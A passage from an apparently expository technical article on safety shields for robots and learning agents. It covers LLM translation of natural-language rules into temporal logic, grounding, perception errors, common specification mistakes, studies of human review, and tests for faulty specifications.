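The last choice is often the value of a confidence threshold. An image detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the software ignores any that score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the shield would miss a half-hidden worker who scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, it would detect the worker but might also stop the arm for a coat on a hook. The engineers could instead add a separate proposition, "unsure", and a rule that the arm must move slowly whenever it is true.

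None of these choices appears in the formula, so two factories could use the same formula and get shields that behave quite differently.

### Matching phrases to known objects

Grounding means linking a phrase to the right item in the system's vocabulary. Lang2LTL, the system presented in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), does this for robots that follow navigation commands. It uses a database that gives each landmark a name, a description (such as the street and the type of shop) and a function that returns 1 or 0 depending on the robot's current state.

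Take the command to go to "the store on Main Street", but only after "the bank". GPT-4 first picks out the two phrases. A language model then turns each phrase r and each landmark description z into a list of numbers, g(r) and g(z), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picks the landmark with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity(r, z) = g(r) · g(z) / (‖g(r)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

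Here the store becomes "walmart" and the bank becomes "chase". A smaller model translates the sentence with placeholders in place of the landmarks, and the program then puts the landmarks back in to get F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

On commands for 21 cities, Lang2LTL found the phrases that refer to landmarks with 98.0 per cent accuracy and matched them to the landmarks with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The complete system translated 81.8 per cent of the commands correctly. If the map contains two identical landmarks, such as two Starbucks cafés, the system picks one at random. It matches each phrase to the most similar landmark with no cut-off, so even a phrase for a place missing from the database gets a match. A wrong match in a "go to" command sends the robot to the wrong place, while one in a "never enter" command lets the robot enter the place it was meant to avoid.

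Lang2LTL also avoids the labelling problem, because the database already contains a working true-or-false function for every landmark. With a good map and a position sensor, "near the bank" is easy to compute, but there is no such database for "too close to a person".

### Scoring translation and grounding separately

Many tests of translators don't measure grounding, because they compare formulas that still contain placeholders or supply the correct meaning of each phrase in advance. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores each step separately. Its sentences concern a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. In one warehouse sentence, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass), and dropping off "the long chair" at the loading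 dock has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock).

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence that already has correct placeholders (NL2TL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching a single proposition, best result | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
| Matching every proposition in a sentence, best result | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |

The warehouse is hardest because it has 80 kinds of object, each with several names. Telling the model everything that exists in the world did not reliably help. The prompt that did this lowered the share of correctly matched propositions in six of nine comparisons, though it also contained fewer worked examples.

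The grounding tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, which are small and old, so current models would probably do much better. The test sentences are also artificial, because a program made them by filling 43 templates with unusual synonyms, such as "long chair" for "bench", that few warehouse managers would use. But the gap between the first row and the other two shows that a translation score is a poor measure of whether a formula refers to the right things.

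English and colleagues also gave each sentence one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it. In the warehouse, 46.2 per cent of NL2TL's formulas classified both traces correctly, although the same kind of prompt had matched every proposition in fewer than 8 per cent of the sentences. A formula can apparently pass this test with wrong propositions. For example, if a rule requires that at least one of three things always holds, the result on both traces may not depend on the third.

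### Turning a standard into a distance condition

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, went from the text of an industrial standard to a running robot. The standard is ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a machine's control system that are responsible for safety. The researchers prompted a language model to act as a senior functional safety expert and to extract the quantities that matter. The result was a condition on the distance d between robot and person at time t:

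d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

Here v_max is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, and T_stop is the time from taking an image to sending a safety signal. The margin d_offset allows for braking, and the researchers suggest setting it to 1.5 times the robot's maximum braking distance. The language model is used only at the design stage, and engineers check its output. At run time, ordinary software evaluates the condition.

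A detector draws a box round each person in the camera image, and the software projects the box into the robot's coordinates to estimate d, the distance between the person and the robot. If d is below a preset minimum, the robot stops. If the person is in a warning zone beyond that minimum, the robot moves at reduced speed, and if the person is further away, it moves at full speed. The software uses the newest image and discards older ones. It also triggers an emergency stop if the calculation takes too long or the power supply becomes unstable.

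Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker. T_stop averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, with a maximum of 58. They did not report how often the detector missed a person, or test whether the extracted condition matches the standard.

A short calculation suggests that the condition needs such a test. According to Huang and colleagues, it should ensure that the robot reaches a safe state before the person reaches the robot. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second and needs 0.3 metres to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. With the longest measured delay, the required distance is 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.3, or about 0.6 metres. Steady braking from that speed takes 0.6 seconds, during which the person walks 0.96 metres. If the robot starts to react only at 0.6 metres, it is still moving at about 0.7 metres a second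 when the two meet. The condition has no term for how far the person walks while the robot brakes. Slowing down in the warning zone would reduce the danger, but the condition does not require it.

The researchers also tried two vaguer categories, "anomalous" objects and "anomalous" behaviour. They measured performance by the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and the result for one set of objects was 0.45. A shield that relied on these labels would often be wrong about whether its rule applied.

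### Rules with numbers in them

The distance condition compares d, which the person partly controls, with the robot's speed, which the robot controls. Ordinary LTL has only true-or-false propositions. An engineer could define "far_enough" to stand for the whole comparison, but the safety game would then not represent which speeds make it true. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, note that earlier shielding methods therefore need people to divide such quantities into steps by hand. Smaller steps make the shield more precise but the game much bigger.

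LTL modulo theories replaces atomic propositions with statements from a mathematical theory, such as arithmetic on whole or real numbers. "y ≤ x" can then appear directly in a formula. To build a shield from such a formula, the software does the following:

1. It replaces each numerical statement with a new true-or-false proposition.
2. It works out which combinations of these propositions the agent can make true for each kind of input from the environment, and adds this information to the formula. Otherwise the game could rely on impossible combinations, such as a speed both below 1 and above 2.
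3. It solves the resulting true-or-false game with existing tools.
4. At run time, if the agent's output is unsafe, a solver finds a number that fits a safe combination.

In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. The rule is

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

The environment gives x = 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent answers y = 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four answers are fine. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

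When several values are safe, the solver can return the one closest to the agent's choice. For a robot, this could mean a slightly lower speed instead of a full stop. On 13 specifications from an earlier study, producing the final output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. The software can also build a simpler shield that follows one fixed strategy. This shield is faster to compute, but it sometimes overrides safe outputs that don't match its strategy.

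Writing the numbers into the formula can reveal a badly posed rule. For example, G(d ≥ 0.06v + 0.45), with d in metres and the robot's speed v in metres per second, allows any speed up to about 0.83 when d = 0.5. But if a person walks to within 0.4 metres, even v = 0 violates the rule, so the specification is unrealizable unless the environment model excludes such approaches. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) covers how to explain failures of this kind. A rule such as "whenever d is below the minimum, command a stop" avoids the problem because it requires only an action the robot can take.

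### How labelling errors add up

Even with the right formula, a labelling function that is almost always correct will fail sooner or later. Suppose a detector misses a person in view in 0.1 per cent of images, and the misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. At one image every 35 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take 35 seconds.

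Consecutive images are nearly identical, so misses are not independent. If a shadow or a stack of boxes hides a worker in one image, it probably hides the worker in the next one too. If misses were independent, most would be harmless, because the system would almost certainly detect the worker in the next image. The chance of missing the worker in three given images in a row would be one in a billion.

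Suppose the overall miss rate is still 0.1 per cent, but misses come in runs of 50 images. The chance that 1,000 steps include any misses falls to about 2 per cent, but each run lasts 1.75 seconds, long enough for a person to walk nearly three metres without the shield reacting. The average miss rate is a poor guide to the danger because it is the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues use two computers, which protects against hardware faults but may not prevent these misses, because two copies of one detector looking at similar images will tend to miss the same person.

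One remedy is for the perception system to return a set of possible states, and for the shield to allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled test images to size these sets so that a set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent.

For example, if the cart at the barrier crossing is moving at speed 2 and the sensor reports "3 or 4 cells", the table for 4 cells allows speeds 1 and 2, but the table for 3 cells allows only speed 1. The shield therefore allows only speed 1, which is safe in either case. If the sensor instead reports "1 or 2 cells", no action is safe in both states, so the shield has no action to allow. Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person in such cases.

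The 99 per cent figure holds only if the images in use resemble the test images, and a different controller can change the images by taking the system to different places. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore estimates error rates separately for each true state and, because the data are limited, gives each rate as a range. The ranges can be wide. Even if a detector misses nobody in 1,000 labelled images, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

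The shield uses these ranges and the readings so far to calculate which probabilities the possible states could have. It allows an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of them. In four simulated tasks, including keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, this approach and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with a proof was too slow for the largest models. The calculation also assumes that, given the true state, each reading is independent of the others. This assumption fails if the state leaves out the shadow that hides the worker, because the shadow can cause a long run of misses.

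### Learning the environment model from the system's own runs

Documents can supply only part of an environment model. Huang and colleagues took the form of their distance condition from a standard, but they measured the delay on their own hardware, and the braking distance depends on the individual robot.

Dynamic shielding, developed by Waga and colleagues, builds its model from the agent's training runs. It still needs a written specification, because learning the rules from those runs is a separate problem. The software first arranges the runs as a tree, where each state represents one sequence of actions and responses. It then uses a variant of the RPNI algorithm to merge states that appear to behave alike. Merging lets the shield apply what it learned in one situation to another that the agent has not tried.

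The original algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so it often merges safe states with dangerous ones, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues merge two states only if they share a sufficiently long sequence of later actions and responses.

Actions the agent has never tried in a given state count as safe, because otherwise the shield would block everything at the start and the agent could not learn. In the cart example, suppose the cart is one cell from the crossing at speed 2, chooses speed 1 and fails. The shield now blocks that choice, but speed 2 is untested there and still counts as safe, so the shield does not yet keep the cart out of that state. Unless merging supplies the missing information, the cart has to fail a second time before the shield blocks the earlier move that led there. A hand-made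 model would have prevented both failures.

Waga and colleagues tested dynamic shielding on seven simulated tasks, training 30 controllers per task with each method. Dynamic shielding gave the fewest training episodes with violations on every task. Compared with unshielded training, it reduced them by about 77 per cent in a car-racing game, but by only about 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid world with a second robot. Among the finished controllers, the share of test episodes without a violation rose from 57 to 100 per cent in a taxi game but fell from 80 to 73 per cent in the grid world, probably because the shield had also blocked useful exploration. Dynamic shielding added at most about two and a half hours of computing time per controller.

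The method assumes that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result, so Waga and colleagues removed from the tasks any randomness that the shield could not observe. They also grouped the shield's observations into a limited number of categories, so people still did part of the labelling. They prove that the shield becomes safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. Until then, the agent learns about dangers partly by running into them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a railway.

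If a system behaves randomly, the software must also learn probabilities. Estimates from limited data are never exact, and a shield that treats them as exact loses its guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a learned model that allows a range of probabilities. It includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the shield permits every safe way of behaving in that model and no unsafe one. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

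## How a valid formula can misstate a requirement

The obvious translation of the rule "keep out of the crossing while the barrier is closed" is G(closed → ¬in), where "in" is true while the cart is on the crossing. Another engineer might write G((closed ∧ ¬in) → X ¬in), which means that a cart outside the crossing when the barrier is closed must still be outside one step later. Both formulas are grammatical and reasonable readings of the rule. But if the barrier can close at any moment, the first produces a shield that never lets the cart cross.

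### Two readings of the barrier rule

G(closed → ¬in) is a presence rule, because it forbids being on the crossing. G((closed ∧ ¬in) → X ¬in) is an entry rule, because it forbids only driving onto it. They disagree about this run:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | open | closed | closed |
| Cart | outside | on the crossing | outside |

The cart breaks the presence rule at moment 2. It never breaks the entry rule, because the barrier was open when it set off.

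The safety game shows how each formula constrains the cart. The cart moves as in the earlier example, but the crossing now covers the cells d = 0 and d = −1, so the cart cannot jump over it. At each step the cart sees the barrier, picks a speed and moves. The environment then determines whether the barrier is open or closed when the cart arrives.

Under the presence rule, every move onto the crossing is unsafe, because the environment can close the barrier just as the cart gets there. The calculation therefore gives the same table as for a barrier that is always closed. The cart drives up to the crossing and waits forever, even while the barrier is open. A realizability check does not detect this problem, because the cart can satisfy the rule by never crossing, which makes the rule realizable.

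Under the entry rule, the closed barrier still stops the cart, but the open one doesn't. These are the speeds each shield allows while the barrier is open:

| Cells to the crossing | Rule | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | presence | 0 | 0 | outside the safe region |
| d = 1 | entry | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| d = 2 | presence | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
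| d = 2 | entry | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| d = 3 | both | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

At d = 3 the two shields agree. Neither allows speed 2, because it would take the cart to d = 1, and if the barrier closed at that moment, the cart would be going too fast to stop. The entry rule therefore still limits the cart's speed as it approaches an open barrier.

The entry rule also has a gap, because it lets a cart enter while the barrier is open, stop on the crossing and stay there after the barrier closes. To require the cart to clear the crossing, an author has to add a second rule, such as G((closed ∧ in) → (X ¬in ∨ XX ¬in)), which gives the cart two steps to leave. Even a stopped cart can leave in two steps if the track ahead is free.

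The better choice also depends on the environment model, so nobody can judge a formula from the written requirement alone. If warning lights flash for a few steps before the barrier closes, and the model includes them, the presence rule gives a useful shield because it lets the cart enter whenever the lights are off.

### Rules that are too weak

A formula is too weak if it allows a run that its author meant to forbid, and the shield then permits harm. Each run in the table below breaks the requirement but satisfies the wrong formula. Each pair of braces lists the propositions that are true at one moment, and the last moment repeats forever.

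| Error | Requirement | Intended formula | Wrong formula | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | The two roads never both have green | G ¬(green1 ∧ green2) | ¬(green1 ∧ green2) | {green1} {green1, green2} |
| "After" covers too little | After an alarm, the pump stays off | G(alarm → G ¬pump) | G(alarm → ¬pump) | {alarm} {pump} |
| "Unless" covers too much | At a red signal, stop, and send a report unless the operator waives it | G(red → (stop ∧ (report ∨ waived))) | G((red ∧ ¬waived) → (stop ∧ report)) | {red, waived} |
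| "Eventually" instead of "next" | When a person enters, the arm stops at the next step | G(person → X stopped) | G(person → F stopped) | {person} {} {stopped} |
| Invented condition | Stop at a red signal | G(red → stop) | G((red ∧ traffic) → stop) | {red} |
| Trigger that never occurs | The pump stops at high and low pressure | G((high ∨ low) → ¬pump) | G((high ∧ low) → ¬pump) | {high, pump} |

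Without its G, a formula applies only to the first moment of the run. In the pump example, the English "and" has become a logical "and". The pressure is never high and low at once, so the condition is never true and every run satisfies the rule. Logicians say such a rule holds vacuously.

### Rules that are too strong

A formula is too strong if it forbids a run that satisfies the requirement and that its author meant to allow. The shield then blocks useful work, as it does with the presence rule at the crossing.

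| Error | Requirement | Intended formula | Wrong formula | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of weak "until" | The gate stays locked until a guard arrives | (locked U guard) ∨ G locked | locked U guard | {locked} |
| Omitted exception | The doors stay locked while the train moves, except in an evacuation | G((moving ∧ ¬evacuation) → locked) | G(moving → locked) | {moving, evacuation} |
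| Strong "next" in a run that ends | One step after a pick-up, the gripper is closed | G(pickup → X_w closed) | G(pickup → X closed) | {pickup}, then the run ends |

The LTL formula "locked U guard" requires a guard to arrive eventually, whereas the English "locked until a guard arrives" usually leaves open whether anyone ever comes. The weak version of the "until" operator also accepts a gate that stays locked for ever, and only this version gives a safety specification.

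The gripper example concerns runs that end. In finite-trace LTL, the ordinary next, X p, requires that a next moment exist and that p hold there. The weak next, X_w p, requires p at the next moment only if there is one. On infinite traces the two mean the same, so the mistake appears only when someone moves a formula from one logic to the other. For example, on an infinite trace, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) describes a light that keeps blinking after it first turns red. No finite trace with a red moment can satisfy it, because every red moment requires another one two steps later.

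Some formulas are both too strong and too weak. Students asked to write "red cannot stay on for three states in a row" sometimes wrote G ¬XXX red. This formula bans red in every state from the fourth onwards, so it forbids red in the fourth state alone, which the requirement allows. It also allows red in all of the first three states, which the requirement forbids. The correct formula is G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ XX red).

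All the wrong formulas above pass a syntax check, which tests only whether each operator has the right number of parts in the right places. Engineers tend to notice a rule that is too strong, because the agent keeps getting stuck and somebody looks for the reason, but a rule that is too weak can go unnoticed until the accident it should have prevented. If a shield never intervenes, its rule may be too weak or the agent may simply be behaving well, and the two cases look the same. Engineers who correct only the errors they notice will therefore tend to loosen their rules.

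### How often people make these mistakes

The research in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed.

The surveys had four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which helped find mistakes that experts might not think of. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were about a panel with three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, so the formulas were much simpler than those for a real machine.

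| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a formula in English, share wrong | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English, share wrong | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out G, and every question had at least one answer with this error. Strong "until" caused the most trouble in reading formulas, and half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud mistook it for the weak version.

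Some readers also assume that "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true, a mistake that *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the subject. Under this reading, "red U green" would require a traffic light's red light to go off when the green one comes on. But the sequence {red} {red, green}, where both lights are on in the second step, satisfies the formula.

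Experts also misread "eventually" (F). Four of the researchers' answers for "red is on in exactly one state" had the form F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which means that red is on at some moment and stays off afterwards. The formula does not restrict earlier states, so {red} {} {red} {} satisfies it even though red comes on twice. These researchers seem to have read F as picking out the first moment when red is on. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

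A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), included 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logic. They wrote 33.7 per cent of their formulas incorrectly. This figure may overstate how often experts err in careful work, because the symposium allotted only 15 minutes to the survey and fewer than half of the group claimed to know the finite-trace version of the logic in particular. But the respondents wrote short formulas about coloured lights, and most of them could take more time by finishing later.

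The choice of notation also affects how often people formalize a requirement correctly. Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared LTL with property specification patterns, which are templates like those in Dwyer's catalogue, and with the Event Processing Language, which describes patterns in streams of events. In a related experiment, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants write compliance rules in these languages. Rules written with patterns were more often correct overall, although advanced users seemed to do equally well with patterns and the Event Processing Language. With templates, writers don't have to choose and nest the operators themselves, which is where many of the errors in the tables above arise.

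### Judging whether a specification is safe

Checking a specification is harder than explaining one formula in English, because a specification is safe only if every run it allows is safe. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people, some recruited from formal-methods research groups, could do this checking. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that compares measured quantities with numbers over set periods of time.

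Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose members never moved. For each specification, they had to decide whether it was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether it allowed a plan that lost, or whether no plan could satisfy it. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned more for more correct answers.

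Participants judged the specifications correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of searching for a losing one.

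Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who rated themselves most familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred specifications written out in English to formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which suggests that the symbols were not the main obstacle.

The task was new to all the participants, and a mistake only meant missing a bonus. Engineers reviewing rules for a machine they know might do much better. But the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and the grid was simple. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people can easily interpret formal specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

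### Language models that copy a program's mistakes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested specifications that language models wrote for C programs. These specifications were contracts rather than temporal logic formulas. A contract states what must be true before a function runs and when it finishes, and the tool Frama-C tries to prove that the program obeys it.

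The test set had 1,403 programs from programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) wrote contracts from the problem descriptions and programs, without being told which programs were correct. A faithful contract should make the proof fail for a faulty program, so if the proof succeeds, the contract has missed the bug.

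Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but ignores the last entry. A contract that only requires the result to be some number from the list is too weak to expose the bug. If the contract instead requires the largest number among all entries except the last, it repeats the bug, and Wang and colleagues call it "misled".

Adding up the three models' attempts on the 903 faulty programs gives these totals:

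| Contract | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 979 | 36% |
| Faithful to the requirement | 676 | 25% |
| Wrong in meaning, though the proof failed | 368 | 14% |
| Copied the program's mistake, so the proof succeeded | 111 | 4% |
| Too weak, so the proof succeeded | 74 | 3% |
| Impossible to classify reliably | 501 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 wrote syntactically valid contracts for 81 per cent of the faulty programs, compared with 54 and 57 per cent for the other two models. Yet its share of faithful contracts was only 26 per cent, compared with 25 and 24 per cent for the others. Its true share may be higher, because 303 of its contracts were too complex to classify automatically. The automatic classification ran each contract on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judges.

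Prompting the models to derive the expected behaviour from the description before reading the code raised the number of faithful contracts only from 676 to 680. When Wang and colleagues also had the models revise their contracts in response to Frama-C's results, the number rose to 799, or 29 per cent. GPT-5.5's results were best after one revision and then got worse, apparently because it failed to identify contracts that were already right.

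These models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and contracts for loops are harder to write than many shield rules, so the percentages do not carry over to LTL. But a model that translates a rulebook while also seeing the code or logs of an existing controller may still copy the controller's mistakes into the rules that should have caught them.

### What human approval can catch

A common proposal is to have a language model write the formulas and a person approve each one. The experiments suggest that this catches fewer mistakes than it seems to. Suppose 15 of 100 formulas are wrong, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer then approves about 86 formulas, nine of them wrong, so the share of wrong formulas falls only from 15 to about 10 per cent.

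The reviewer may also share the writer's misunderstanding. Someone who reads U as weak "until" will see nothing wrong with "locked U guard". Translating the formula back into English may not help, because the presence rule and the entry rule can both be translated as "keep out of the crossing while the barrier is closed".

Help from users did nearly double nl2spec's accuracy on hard sentences, but those users corrected small pieces of each translation instead of approving finished formulas.

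People also make fewer mistakes with single runs than with whole formulas. The symposium group was wrong 8.3 per cent of the time when judging whether a run satisfied a formula, compared with 19.8 per cent when describing formulas in English and 33.7 per cent when writing formulas. Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers example runs next to a specification, and having them choose between several specifications instead of accepting or rejecting one.

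In the cart example, a reviewer could look at a run in which the barrier closes while the cart is already on the crossing, and say whether the cart did anything wrong. A railway manager can judge this without knowing temporal logic, and the answer determines whether the shield should enforce the presence rule or the entry rule.

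## Tests that find a wrong specification before it is enforced

No software can fully test whether a formula captures its intended meaning. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) states, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence." A program can compare a formula with another formula, a trace or a model, but the intended meaning exists only in the author's head and in an informal text. If the author wrote that meaning down formally, the same doubt would apply to the new version.

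A sentence can also have different meanings in different settings. One of Acar and Goldweber's examples is the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. Under the card industry's security standard, each request needs a two-way exchange of certificates and a signed token for payments. Where the only requirement is two independent layers of protection, certificates plus a list of approved network addresses are also enough. A test based only on the sentence cannot determine which of these meanings the formula should express.

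Partial tests can still find many errors:

| Test | What it needs besides the formula | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | the other rules | rules that no run can satisfy together | wrong rules that fit with the others |
| Triviality | a model of what can happen | rules that forbid nothing | wrong rules that forbid something |
| Realizability | a model, a goal and assumptions | rules that are too strong | rules that are too weak |
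| Inclusion | trusted safety rules in LTL | conflicts with those rules | errors that those rules don't cover |
| Equivalence | a reference formula | every difference from the reference | errors in the reference |
| Labelled traces | runs marked allowed or forbidden | errors that change the result on one of these runs | all other errors |
| Back-translation | the requirement and a language model | errors that show up in English | differences that the English blurs |
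| Agreement | several translations | ambiguous text | mistakes that all the translations share |
| Bounds on meaning | several translations and a judge | candidates that are too weak to enforce | wrong answers from the judge |
| Abstaining | examples with known formulas | translations the model is unsure of | confident mistakes |

### Contradictions and rules that forbid nothing

LTLGuard's solver checks whether any trace can satisfy all the rules together. A formula can pass this check and still mean the opposite of its requirement. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a translation that changes "greater than" to "less than". Both versions are satisfiable, so the solver gives the same answer for each. A rule that requires a robot to stay less than two metres from people would also pass.

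A triviality check looks for rules that have no effect. The simplest version tests whether any trace violates the formula. This would have caught the NeuroSTAR formula that was true of every run, but not the faulty pump rule G((high ∧ low) → ¬pump), because logic alone does not rule out pressure that is high and low at once. The software needs a model of the pump to determine that this never happens.

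A more general version, known in model checking as vacuity detection, replaces part of the formula and checks whether the result changes. Replacing ¬pump with "false" turns the pump rule into G ¬(high ∧ low). Every run in the model still satisfies the rule, so the part about the pump makes no difference. The fault may also lie in the model. If the model leaves out people walking into the robot's work area, every rule about them will look trivial.

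### Whether the cart can ever cross

Some rules are free of contradiction but can be satisfied only with a helpful environment. A realizability check finds these. The two readings of the barrier rule show how to use it:

- Presence rule: G(closed → ¬in)
- Entry rule: G((closed ∧ ¬in) → X ¬in)

The cart and the environment take turns as before. Each rule is realizable by itself, because a cart that never crosses satisfies both. To test whether the cart can do its job, the author adds the goal F in, which requires the cart to enter the crossing at some point. Now neither specification is realizable, because the barrier might stay closed for ever. The author therefore also adds the assumption G F ¬closed, which means that the barrier keeps reopening. The complete test formula is

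G F ¬closed → (rule ∧ F in)

With the entry rule, the cart has a strategy that always works. It drives to d = 1, stops and waits. Since the barrier keeps reopening, the cart eventually sees it open and moves onto the crossing at speed 1. The barrier may close just as the cart arrives, but the entry rule permits this because the barrier was open when the cart set off.

With the presence rule, the environment can always prevent success. It keeps the barrier open while the cart is outside, closes it at the moment the cart arrives on the crossing, and then reopens it. The cart must either stay outside and never reach its goal or enter and break the rule. The barrier keeps reopening in both cases, so the environment satisfies the assumption.

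| What the software tests | Presence rule | Entry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | realizable | realizable |
| Rule and goal | unrealizable | unrealizable |
| Rule and goal, if the barrier keeps reopening | unrealizable | realizable |

The environment's winning strategy helps to explain the failure. An engineer who sees a barrier closing without warning may decide that either the rule or the model is wrong. The presence rule also passes if the model includes warning lights that flash for at least one step before the barrier closes, and the barrier is repeatedly open with the lights off. A cart waiting at d = 1 can then set off when the lights are off, and it is past the crossing by the time the barrier can close.

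The goal is only for the test. Since F in is not a safety specification, the shield enforces the rule without it.

A realizable specification can still be unfaithful. The entry rule passes the realizability test even though it lets the cart park on the crossing after the barrier closes. A strategy that satisfies a formula also satisfies every weaker formula, so a rule never fails this test for being too weak. Contradictory assumptions make every rule pass, because the test formula then requires nothing. The software should check the assumptions for contradictions first.

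### Comparison with trusted safety rules

Some projects already have a few LTL safety rules that people trust. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, use such rules to check new formulas for driving tasks. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, first matches the names of the propositions in the new formula to those in the trusted rules. It then turns the task formula φ and each safety rule ψ into automata and checks language inclusion:

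L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

Here L(φ) is the set of runs that φ allows. Inclusion holds if every run that carries out the task also obeys the safety rule. If inclusion fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a run that φ allows and ψ forbids. A language model explains what went wrong, and the system uses another prompt to get a corrected formula. The system repeats this up to 25 times.

Li and colleagues tested AutoSafeLTL on 50 driving instructions written by a GPT model. Only one of its initial formulas complied with the safety rule. After repairs, the system produced 36 formulas, taking an average of six rounds for each. None violated the rule, because the system never releases a formula that fails the check. Li and colleagues judged that 88 per cent of the output formulas matched the meaning of the instructions.

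Inclusion alone does not show that a formula still describes the task. A contradictory formula passes because it allows no runs at all. Something similar happened in the study's main example, which begins with an instruction to go straight for 200 metres. The first formula required F straight_200m, but after the repairs this part had become

F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

Every run satisfies the repaired specification, because the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does. The repair had removed the requirement, which a triviality check would have detected.

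The trusted rules need testing too. As printed, the safety rule in this example means that a car that never turns right and never goes straight for 500 metres must be at its destination at every moment, including the start. Li and colleagues take the safety rules as given, so their loop would revise every new formula to fit any mistake in those rules.

### Reference formulas and labelled traces

A solver can compare a formula φ with a reference ψ by searching for a run that satisfies one but not the other (φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ). If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. This test detects any difference from the reference, but somebody must already have written the correct formula, so it is mainly useful for scoring translators.

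References can also be wrong. When Saha and colleagues cleaned their benchmark collections, they removed 48.43 per cent of the data. In another dataset, *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints G ¬crate_8 as the formula for "Never pick up crate 8". Under the paper's naming rules, crate_8 means the robot is near the crate and p_crate_8 means it picks the crate up, so the printed formula forbids the robot to go near the crate.

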